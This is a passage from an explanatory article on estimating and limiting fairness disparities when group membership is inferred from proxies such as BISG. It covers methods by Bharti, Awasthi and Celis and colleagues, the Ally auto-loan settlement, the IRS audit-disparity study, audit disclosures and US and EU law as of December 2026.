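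Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants, with 250 in each combination of predicted group and true outcome. It approves 200 of the 250 repayers in each predicted group, so TPRD appears to be zero. The predictor is 96% accurate and mislabels 20 members of each group.

In the worst case, all 40 mislabelled people are repayers. If the 20 from group a were all approved and the 20 from group b were all refused, the lender approved 220 of group a's 250 repayers and 180 of group b's 250, a true disparity of 16 points.

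In general, let U(a) be the share of all applicants who have label a but belong to group b, and let U(b) be the reverse. Let r(a) be the share of applicants who have label a and would repay, and t(a) the approval rate among them. If all the mistakes concern repayers, the true groups' shares of applicants who would repay are

R(a) = r(a) − U(a) + U(b)
R(b) = r(b) + U(a) − U(b)

The limits on TPRD are then

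highest TPRD = M + U(b) × [1/R(a) + 1/R(b)]
lowest TPRD = M − U(a) × [1/R(a) + 1/R(b)]

where M = r(a) × t(a) / R(a) − r(b) × t(b) / R(b). The worst-case violation is whichever limit is further from zero. Replacing repayers with defaulters gives the limits for false positive rates. The two worst cases cannot occur together, because the same mistakes cannot all concern repayers and all concern defaulters.

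These formulas assume that each predicted group has enough approved people, and enough refused people, to contain all of its wrong labels:

U(a) / r(a) ≤ t(a) ≤ 1 − U(a) / r(a)

The same must hold for group b and for defaulters. A developer can check this without seeing true groups and outcomes together, which is not possible for the assumptions in some rival methods. But when a group is small, the predictor must be very accurate to meet the condition, and BISG would often fail. If 10% of applicants have label b and a fifth of them would default, those defaulters make up 2% of all applicants. At most 1% of all applicants can then be wrongly labeled b, which is a tenth of the people with that label.

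### When equalising the predicted groups is not best

Bharti and colleagues also show how to make the worst case as small as possible. If the predictor makes equally many mistakes in both directions, a developer should equalise the predicted groups. Otherwise, the developer should leave a gap between them.

Suppose the predictor is still 96% accurate, but all 40 mistakes are members of group b with label a.

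| | Predicted groups equal | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Approved repayers with label a | 200 of 250 | 179 of 250 |
| Approved repayers with label b | 200 of 250 | 200 of 250 |
| Apparent TPRD | 0 points | −8 points |
| Range of possible TPRD | −7 to +26 points | −17 to +16 points |

With equal rates, the danger is that the lender refused all 40 of the people with wrong labels. Group a would then have 200 approvals among 210 repayers, and group b would have 200 among 290. Lowering the approval rate for people with label a centres the range on zero, which reduces the worst case from 26 points to about 17. The exact condition for the smallest worst case is

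M = [U(a) − U(b)] / 2 × [1/R(a) + 1/R(b)]

To meet this condition, the developer randomly changes some of a finished classifier's decisions. Each combination of predicted group and original decision has its own probability of approval. A linear program chooses these four probabilities to keep the expected loss low while satisfying the condition for both repayers and defaulters. The paper states the condition correctly in its theorem, but its linear program has two signs reversed, so anyone implementing the method should follow the theorem.

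In a simulation with 1,000 classifiers and a 96% accurate predictor, equalising the predicted groups worked as well as the correction when the predictor's mistakes were balanced. When all the mistakes were in one direction, equalising raised the worst-case false positive rate disparity above that of the original classifiers, while the correction reduced it substantially.

Bharti and colleagues also used CheXpert, a collection of 224,316 chest X-rays, with sex as the protected attribute. One neural network predicted sex from the image with an error rate of 2.3%, and another predicted whether the image showed any abnormality. The correction reduced the worst-case TPRD from about 10 points to 6, with a small increase in prediction loss. However, simply equalising the predicted groups left a smaller true disparity than the correction did. Bharti and colleagues reply that a developer without the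 true groups could not have known this. Their reply is reasonable, but the result shows that the correction can improve the guarantee without necessarily making the classifier fairer.

### Why the most accurate predictor may not be the best

The direction of a predictor's mistakes also affects estimates of disparity. Awasthi and colleagues analyse this assuming that, among people with the same true group and outcome, the predictor's mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's decisions. The assumption would hold if the predictor used only names and the classifier used only features unrelated to names within each group.

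Wrong labels then shrink the apparent gap, as they did in the neighbourhood with two surnames. Suppose each group has 100 people who would repay, and the lender approves 80% of them in group a and 60% in group b, so the true TPRD is 20 points.

| Predictor | Accuracy among repayers | Rate for label a | Rate for label b | Estimated TPRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 wrong labels in each group | 80% | 76.0% | 64.0% | 12.0 points |
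| 40 wrong labels, all in group b | 80% | 74.3% | 60.0% | 14.3 points |
| 46 wrong labels, all in group b | 77% | 73.7% | 60.0% | 13.7 points |

The third predictor is less accurate than the first but gives a better estimate. When all its mistakes are in group b, everyone it still labels b belongs to b, so the estimated rate for that group is exactly right. Awasthi and colleagues prove that when both groups have the same number of repayers and the total number of mistakes is fixed, the estimate is closest to the truth if all the mistakes fall in one group.

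Uneven mistakes made the result worse in the example based on Bharti and colleagues' bound, where equalising the predicted groups left a possible disparity of 26 points instead of 16. The results differ because Awasthi and colleagues assume no link between mistakes and decisions, while Bharti and colleagues allow for the strongest possible link. A developer therefore cannot choose the best predictor without some idea of how its mistakes relate to decisions.

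Under the independence assumption, the shrinkage also has a known size. Let g(a) and g(b) be the shares of the two groups' repayers with the wrong label. With equally many repayers in each group, the estimated gap is the true gap multiplied by

γ = |1 − g(a) − g(b)| / {1 − [g(a) − g(b)]²}

For the first predictor, γ is 0.6, and dividing 12 by 0.6 recovers the true 20 points. An auditor needs a small sample with true groups and outcomes to estimate the error rates.

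Awasthi and colleagues tested this correction on 2,883 English and German footballers in a video game's database. One model predicted whether a player earned more than the median wage, and another predicted his nationality from his name with a 25% error rate. The true disparity averaged 14 points. The uncorrected estimate was wrong by 8.3 points on average, and the estimate corrected with 100 true labels was wrong by 5.4. Measuring the disparity directly from those 100 labels gave an error of 8.4 points.

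The correction failed on UCI Adult, where the predictors of sex and income shared most of their features and the assumption was clearly false. The uncorrected estimate was the most accurate there. An auditor who can obtain true labels can avoid the assumption by choosing whom to ask. Awasthi and colleagues propose asking people with positive outcomes whose predicted group is least certain, and using predicted groups for everyone else. On Adult, this needed far fewer labels than asking people at random. They do not prove that it works in general, and it would leave most of the predictor's confident mistakes uncorrected.

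### Multiaccurate proxies

A predictor can be wrong about individuals and still be useful for training if its errors cancel out within the sets of people a classifier might approve. In the city with a 30-point disparity, they don't cancel out. The census shares imply that the 110 approved applicants include 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 40 = 64 members of group a, six fewer than the true number of 70.

A multiaccurate proxy is a group prediction that avoids such shortfalls for every classifier in a chosen class, such as all linear classifiers. Write q(X) for the proxy's value for a person with features X, and h(X) for a classifier's decision, with 1 for approval. For every classifier h in the class, the proxy must satisfy

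average of h(X) × [A − q(X)] ≈ 0

The proxy's overall average must also match group a's share of the population. If both conditions hold exactly, weighting by q gives the correct approval rates for every classifier in the class. A developer who limits the weighted disparity during training then also limits the true disparity. For true positive rates, the same averages must be close to zero among people with positive outcomes.

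Building this proxy requires more detailed data than BISG. Whoever builds it needs records that contain the protected attribute and all the features that later classifiers will use, plus true outcomes if the aim is to equalise true positive rates. A census table of surnames and neighbourhoods is not enough if a lender's classifier uses income and debts. But the lender needs only the finished proxy, so this arrangement could suit a public agency that holds detailed records and cannot share them.

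In the experiments in *Multiaccurate Proxies for Downstream Fairness* (2021), linear proxies of this kind often worked well in place of the true attribute. They almost never did worse than an ordinary logistic regression trained to predict the attribute, and often did much better. But on some tasks, classifiers trained with them still violated the intended fairness limits.

The exact probability of group membership given all the features, P(A | X), would satisfy the condition for every classifier. Generali Lince and colleagues estimate such probabilities and use them to adjust a finished model's predictions. Each adjustment depends on the original prediction and on how much more common the person's features are in one group than in the other.

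In 2026 they compared this method with others on records of 20,649 law students and 1,994 US communities. Inferring the most likely group for each person or community and then equalising the inferred groups gave a poor trade-off between accuracy and fairness. On the communities data, this approach was clearly worse than FairReg, an existing method that uses group probabilities. The new method matched or outperformed FairReg and FRAPPÉ, another recent method.

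The comparison supports using probabilities instead of labels, but it does not cover the usual case of a lender with a census table, because the training data included the protected attribute alongside all the features. Only the finished model had to work without it. The method also equalises the distribution of predictions rather than true positive rates.

### Correcting the constraint for known error rates

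Celis and colleagues start with noisy group labels and known rates of error. Their correction is another use of the law of total probability. Suppose there are 100 people in each group, 10% of group a have label b, and 30% of group b have label a. Let n(a) and n(b) be the unknown numbers of approved people in the true groups. If the error rates are the same for approved and refused people, then

approved people with label a = 0.9 × n(a) + 0.3 × n(b)
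approved people with label b = 0.1 × n(a) + 0.7 × n(b)

If the lender sees 75 approved people with label a and 35 with label b, the only solution is n(a) = 70 and n(b) = 40. The true disparity is 30 points, but the disparity between the labelled groups is only 19. During training, the developer solves these equations for each classifier and applies the fairness limit to the solution instead of to the labelled groups.

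The framework can handle several groups, limits on differences or ratios, and fairness measures such as false positive rates. It has guarantees on accuracy and fairness. The correction becomes unstable when the labels are poor, because solving the equations requires dividing by one minus the sum of the two error rates. This divisor is 0.6 here, but it would be 0.1 with error rates of 45% in both groups, which would greatly magnify sampling errors.

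A more serious problem is that error rates may vary with features or decisions. Suppose the labels come from postcodes, so the 30 members of group b with the wrong label live in areas where most people belong to group a. If these areas are richer, the lender might approve 60% of those 30 people, compared with 40% of group b overall. The overall error rates and the true approval rates are the same as before, but the lender now sees 81 approved people with label a and 29 with label b.

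| | Mistakes unrelated to approval | Mistakes more common among the approved |
|---|---|---|
| True DD | 30 points | 30 points |
| DD from the labels | 19 points | 31 points |
| DD after the correction | 30 points | 50 points |

In the second case, the correction makes a nearly perfect estimate much worse. A classifier trained to bring the corrected disparity to zero could favour group b. Using separate error rates for approved and refused people would solve the problem for a fixed classifier, but estimating those rates requires true labels for people whose decisions are known. The rates would also change during training, because each new classifier approves different people.

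### The methods compared

| Method | Data required | Assumption | Guarantee | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket from two estimates | True groups for some people in the main dataset, and group probabilities for everyone | The two covariances have the same sign, and the probabilities are accurate | The true disparity lies between the weighted and regression estimates | Few or unrepresentative labels may give the wrong signs |
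| Worst-case bound on equalized odds | One dataset with features and groups, another with features and outcomes, and the predictor's error rates | Each predicted group has enough approved and refused people to contain all its wrong labels | A maximum for each gap, and a correction that makes it as small as possible | It needs a very accurate predictor, and the correction may not reduce the true gap |
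| Rescaled estimate | Predicted groups for everyone, and a small sample with true groups and outcomes | Mistakes are unrelated to decisions among people with the same group and outcome | The true TPRD, apart from sampling error | If the assumption fails, the correction can make the estimate worse |
| Multiaccurate proxy | Groups together with all the features later classifiers will use, and outcomes for true positive rates | The later classifier belongs to the chosen class, and the population is the same | Limiting the weighted disparity also limits the true one | Few organisations have such data, and the proxy failed on some tasks |
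| Noise-corrected constraint | Noisy labels and their error rates | Error rates do not vary with features or decisions within a group | Approximate fairness for the true groups, with limited loss of accuracy | Errors linked to decisions can make the correction harmful |

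## How should auditors and regulators use an inferred attribute?

In the United States, one use of inferred race led to a $98 million settlement with a car lender, and another showed that the tax authority audits Black taxpayers several times as often as other people. Both findings rest on assumptions as well as data, and critics of the settlement often challenged the wrong assumptions.

### The Ally settlement

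Ally, one of the largest US car lenders, reaches most borrowers through car dealers. It sets the lowest interest rate it will accept on a loan. It let dealers add up to 2.5 percentage points to that rate, or up to 2 points for longer loans and for borrowers with the weakest credit, and earn money from the difference.

The CFPB and the Department of Justice examined these markups on more than 800,000 contracts from 2011 and 2012. The files did not record race, so the agencies gave each borrower BISG probabilities and used them directly in their statistical models. According to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2013), Black borrowers paid on average 0.29 percentage points more in markup than similar white borrowers, or over $300 during the life of the loan. The gap was 0.20 points for Hispanic borrowers and 0.22 for Asian and Pacific Islander borrowers. Ally paid $80 million into a fund for borrowers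 and an $18 million penalty, without admitting or denying the findings.

The statistical significance reported in the order accounts only for sampling error. Suppose the average markup in a neighbourhood is 1 point and half the borrowers are Black. Because markups run from 0 to 2.5 points, Black borrowers' average could be anywhere from 0 to 2 points, and the gap anywhere from −2 to +2. Narrowing such a range to 0.29 requires an assumption. The order does not specify the form of the models. If they were regressions on the race probabilities, they relied on markups being unrelated to surname and neighbourhood among otherwise similar borrowers of the same race. If dealers in mostly Black neighbourhoods charged everyone more, that assumption would be false and the regressions would overstate the gap.

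The critics focused on BISG's accuracy. Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee (2015) cited a lender that had tested BISG on its own mortgage applicants and found that it identified only 18.9% of the Black applicants. They also cited the study by Baines and Courchane, in which BISG estimated the Black share of applicants at 11% when the true figure was 7.8%, an overestimate of 41%. The CFPB conceded in internal memos that some commercial methods probably identified individuals more accurately. Its staff preferred public data because lenders could then run the same checks themselves. They also argued that mortgage applicants are unlike the general population, so BISG might do better on car loans.

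These criticisms weaken the estimated gap less than they seem to. The 18.9% figure applies when BISG sorts people into groups, but the agencies' models used probabilities instead. Overestimating the number of Black borrowers can even make the gap look smaller. If every borrower's probability of being Black were 41% too high, a simple regression would understate the gap per borrower by 29%, though the total across borrowers would still be correct because the overestimated number of Black borrowers would exactly offset the error. Real errors are less uniform, so they could make the estimate too high or too low.

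The committee's staff also argued that the CFPB should have compared borrowers with similar credit who used the same dealer at about the same time. If Black and white borrowers tend to use different dealers, a gap can appear across the whole portfolio even though each dealer treats its own customers alike. Before the settlement, Ally had offered additional variables to explain the gaps, but according to the 2013 order, it had not shown that they reflected legitimate business needs. Recording every borrower's race would not have settled this dispute, which is about which disparities the law forbids. *Unsafe at Any Bureaucracy, Part III* (2017), a later staff report from the House Financial Services Committee, argued that the text of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act creates no liability for unequal effects.

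### From a group estimate to individual payments

The agencies then had to decide whom to pay, which is harder to do with BISG than estimating an average. If 100 borrowers each have a 60% probability of belonging to a minority group, and the probabilities are accurate, about 60 of them do, but the agencies can't tell which ones from the probabilities.

The House Financial Services Committee's *Unsafe at Any Bureaucracy, Part II* (2016), another Republican staff report, describes the options. One was to pay people in proportion to their probability, so that a borrower with a 40% probability and a $200 loss would receive $80. This would pay many white borrowers and give most minority borrowers less than they had lost. The CFPB chose cut-offs instead:

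| Combined probability of being Black, Hispanic, Asian or Pacific Islander | Letters sent | Condition for payment | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 95% | 201,212 | None, unless the borrower opted out | 0.46% opted out |
| 50% to 95% | 218,457 | Sign a form confirming eligibility | 47.92% returned the form |

The Department of Justice had objected to automatic payments because white borrowers would receive some of them. 235,319 accounts eventually qualified, almost exactly the number of borrowers the CFPB had announced in 2013 (235,000). A CFPB official told the committee's staff that this "validated the proxy methodology".

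The match is weak evidence because the total depended on the cut-offs. Before choosing them, CFPB employees compared how many payments different rules would produce. The response rate does not measure accuracy either, since someone who ignored the letter may have been white or may not have opened it.

### Racial disparities in tax audits

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) does not record taxpayers' race. In 2021, President Biden ordered federal agencies to assess how their programmes affect racial equity, and the Treasury responded by working with a Stanford team (Stanford HAI, 2023). The resulting study, *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024), covers about 148 million tax returns and 780,000 audits for 2014.

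The researchers estimated each taxpayer's probability of being Black from first name, surname and neighbourhood. They calculated the weighted and regression estimates, which bracket the true disparity if the two covariances from the previous section have the same sign. Both covariances are positive if Black taxpayers are audited more often than others with the same estimated probability of being Black, and if audits become more common within each racial group as that probability rises.

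| Black audit rate minus non-Black audit rate | Weighted estimate | Regression estimate |
|---|---|---|
| All taxpayers | 0.81 points | 1.34 points |
| Claimants of the Earned Income Tax Credit | 2.0 points | 2.9 points |
| Everyone else | 0.10 points | 0.18 points |

These gaps are large relative to the overall audit rate of about 0.5% of returns. The IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. Most of the disparity arose among people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, which supplements the earnings of low- and middle-income workers.

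The finding depends entirely on the signs of the covariances. About 12% of taxpayers are Black, so from the overall totals alone, the Black audit rate minus the rate for everyone else could be anywhere from −0.6 percentage points (if no Black taxpayers were audited) to +4.3 (if only Black taxpayers were). Names and addresses narrow this range, but Elzayn and colleagues report that they still could not tell which group had the higher audit rate using the bounds of Kallus and colleagues.

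Unlike the CFPB, the researchers could test their assumption. Treasury staff matched about 2.5 million taxpayers to North Carolina voter records that include race, and both covariances were clearly positive. Voter records from six other states gave similar results, as did other ways of estimating race, including one that used only location. However, the researchers could not establish the sign of the second covariance among people who did not claim the credit. In North Carolina, the true gap for these people was slightly larger than the regression estimate, so 0.18 points is not a safe upper limit for them.

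Defenders of the IRS's priorities give reasons unrelated to race. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Efforts to Address Equity and Efficiency in EITC Audits* notes that the credit's improper payment rate rose from 24% in 2020 to 32% in 2022, and that the average audit of a claimant takes only five hours. Elzayn and colleagues accept that race played no direct part, because computers select most of these audits without using it. But they found that underreporting of tax does not explain the racial gap in audits. Using audits of randomly chosen taxpayers, they estimated that Black claimants were audited more often than others who had underreported similar amounts.

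The disparity came largely from what the IRS was looking for. Its main programme for these audits targets overclaimed credits, such as claims for children who do not meet the rules. In simulations, targeting the largest total of unpaid tax instead led to a lower audit rate for Black claimants than for others. This change would shift audits towards people who hide business income, which would cost more per audit but recover more tax. An auditor who checked only that the IRS's rules were race-blind would have missed both the disparity and its cause.

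### How to read a range

Suppose a regulator tolerates a demographic disparity of up to 5 percentage points in either direction. What an auditor can conclude then depends on where the range of possible disparities lies relative to zero and to the 5-point limits.

| Range of possible disparities | Who is favoured? | Is the disparity within 5 points? |
|---|---|---|
| +8 to +14 points | Group a | No |
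| +2 to +9 points | Group a | Unknown |
| −3 to +4 points | Unknown | Yes |
| −10 to +70 points | Unknown | Unknown |

When the range excludes zero, the end nearer to zero is the smallest disparity that fits the data and the assumptions. An auditor should report that end as the minimum disparity and should not present the midpoint as the most likely value. Sampling error can move the ends of the range, so the confidence interval should also exclude zero. The minimum can also be wrong if the group shares or any added assumptions are wrong. In the two-area city, a smoothness limit that was too strict gave a minimum of 48 points when the true disparity was 30.

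A range that includes zero is often inconclusive, but it can still show that the disparity is within the tolerance. This is the case in the third row, even though the auditor does not know which group the lender favours. The fourth row is the range for the two-area city, where a report of "no disparity detected" would be true but badly misleading, because a gap of 70 points fits the data as well as a gap of zero.

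A rule that passes any lender whose range includes zero would also let a lender pass by keeping worse records. Without the applicants' areas, for example, the range for the same city widens to −90 to +90 points. A larger sample, which can resolve an inconclusive significance test, cannot narrow this range. To narrow it, the auditor needs a better proxy, some true labels or a defensible assumption.

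The same difficulty arises with legal thresholds. In the two-area city, group b's approval rate could be anywhere from 22% to 120% of group a's, so the auditor cannot say whether the lender would meet the 80% guideline used in US employment. When the range includes the threshold, the regulator has to decide who bears the burden of the uncertainty, and picking a convenient value from the range would hide that decision. The regulator could instead require the lender to collect better evidence, or act only on the smallest disparity the data establish.

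### What an incomplete audit should disclose

Some auditors have the protected attribute for only part of their data and use that part to recommend a fairness method. Tomar tested how missing labels affect the recommendation, using US census survey data and four prediction tasks, including income and employment. The options in each audit were an ordinary model and four fairness methods. Tomar hid between 20% and 100% of the race and sex labels during training but kept all of them for evaluation.

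Hiding labels changed the recommended method in 37.3% of comparisons, while rerunning the audit with every label present but a different random seed changed it in 53.8%. With no labels at all, the recommendation changed in 60.2% of comparisons, but much of this was an artefact. Two of the fairness methods need labels to have any effect, so without them they produced exactly the same model as ordinary training, and the audit broke the tie alphabetically by method name. Counting identical models once reduced the figure to 43.7%.

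The result does not show that missing labels are harmless. The reruns also drew different samples of data, so they varied more than the comparisons with hidden labels did. In any case, a recommendation that changes in half of all reruns is a poor basis for a decision. The evaluation always used the true groups, so the study did not measure uncertainty about the disparity itself.

The study also shows that a fairness score can be misleading. One method, which sets separate cut-offs for each group, reduced the equalized odds gap across combinations of race and sex by 8.7 points, but largely by making the model worse for everyone. Accuracy fell by 13.3 points both for the population as a whole and for the worst-off group.

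To prevent such misreadings, Tomar proposes nine disclosures:

| Purpose | What the audit should report |
|---|---|
| What did the audit compare? | 1. Every method it could have recommended |
| | 2. The selection rule, including any accuracy tolerance and tie-breaker |
| | 3. Which methods gave identical predictions |
| How large is the background noise? | 4. How often the result changes across reruns with complete labels |
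| | 5. The share of labels available, and the number of people whose group is unknown |
| | 6. Whether labels are missing at random, and who lacks them |
| Who bears the cost? | 7. Gaps for combinations of groups, such as race and sex together |
| | 8. Accuracy for the worst-off group, beside overall accuracy |
| | 9. Which group is worst off, and how often that changes between reruns |

An organisation that holds some labels can follow the list with little effort. An auditor with no labels cannot calculate items 4, 7, 8 and 9 directly, and should instead report the range of possible disparities, with and without added assumptions, along with the proxies and the source and date of the group shares.

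### The law in December 2026

In the United States, federal agencies have largely stopped pursuing the kind of case that depended on inferred race. The CFPB's 2026 change to Regulation B ended disparate-impact liability, which applied to neutral lending policies with unequal effects. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the change also narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying for credit and prohibited some credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. A gap like the one at Ally would no longer support a case under the regulation by itself. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act still forbids lenders to treat applicants differently because of their race, and a measured gap could still prompt an investigation into such treatment.

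The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued on 29 October 2026 to overturn the changes. Rouzer's account comes from the National Consumer Law Center, which represents the plaintiffs. The case is the second challenge to the rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. Berry (2026) reported in August, in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, that the Federal Trade Commission has also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the order behind the tax study.

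Some rules still require data on groups. Mortgage lenders must ask applicants for their race, ethnicity and sex, although the rule does not itself limit disparities. New York City's Local Law 144 goes further for automated hiring tools. Tomar explains that it requires a published audit comparing selection rates by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of them. The audit must also state how many people's group is unknown. The city's implementing rules let auditors leave out categories that make up less than 2% of the data, which can hide what happens to small groups.

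The European Union restricts the use of sensitive data, but Article 10(5) of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets providers of high-risk AI systems process data such as racial or ethnic origin when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Providers must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also restrict access to the sensitive data, keep it from other parties and delete it once they have corrected the bias. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending this exception to other AI systems and to the organisations that use them.

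### Should organisations collect the attribute or infer it?

The statistical case for collecting the attribute is strong because true labels for a random sample of applicants identify the disparity. Asking also lets people describe themselves instead of having BISG classify them by name and address. *Assessing Disparate Impact for Machine Learning Credit Scoring Models* (2021), which begins from a sample of about half the US credit population, states in its subtitle that the available data "do not meet analytical requirements".

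People asked for their race may refuse to answer, and those who do answer may be unrepresentative. A lender that holds applicants' race could misuse it or lose it in a data breach. In most US consumer credit, it is also illegal for lenders to ask outside a voluntary self-test. The CFPB based its case for BISG mainly on this restriction, since examiners often need race to look for discrimination and for most loans can only estimate it with a proxy.

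Inferring race instead of asking for it still raises a privacy problem. Someone who leaves a race question blank has declined to reveal their race, but BISG will produce a probability anyway from the name and address on the form. The person may never learn of it and has no chance to correct it. One person's wrong probability hardly affects an average over 800,000 contracts, but it can determine whether that person receives a settlement cheque. This is a good reason to use inferred race only for group statistics and to ask people directly before making any decision about them.

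Leaving disparities unmeasured can also do harm. The IRS's selection process ignored race, and without inference the racial gap in audit rates would have stayed hidden. That gap has practical consequences for low-income families, because the IRS typically freezes a taxpayer's refund during an audit.

One compromise is to limit who sees the data, as in the tax study, where Treasury staff matched names to voter records in a separate, restricted environment and the other researchers received only anonymised results. A regulator of lenders could similarly collect race from a random sample of borrowers, keep the answers away from anyone who makes loan decisions, and use them to check the estimates for everyone else. A few thousand answers would have let the CFPB test the assumption behind the Ally estimate, which neither side in that dispute could do.
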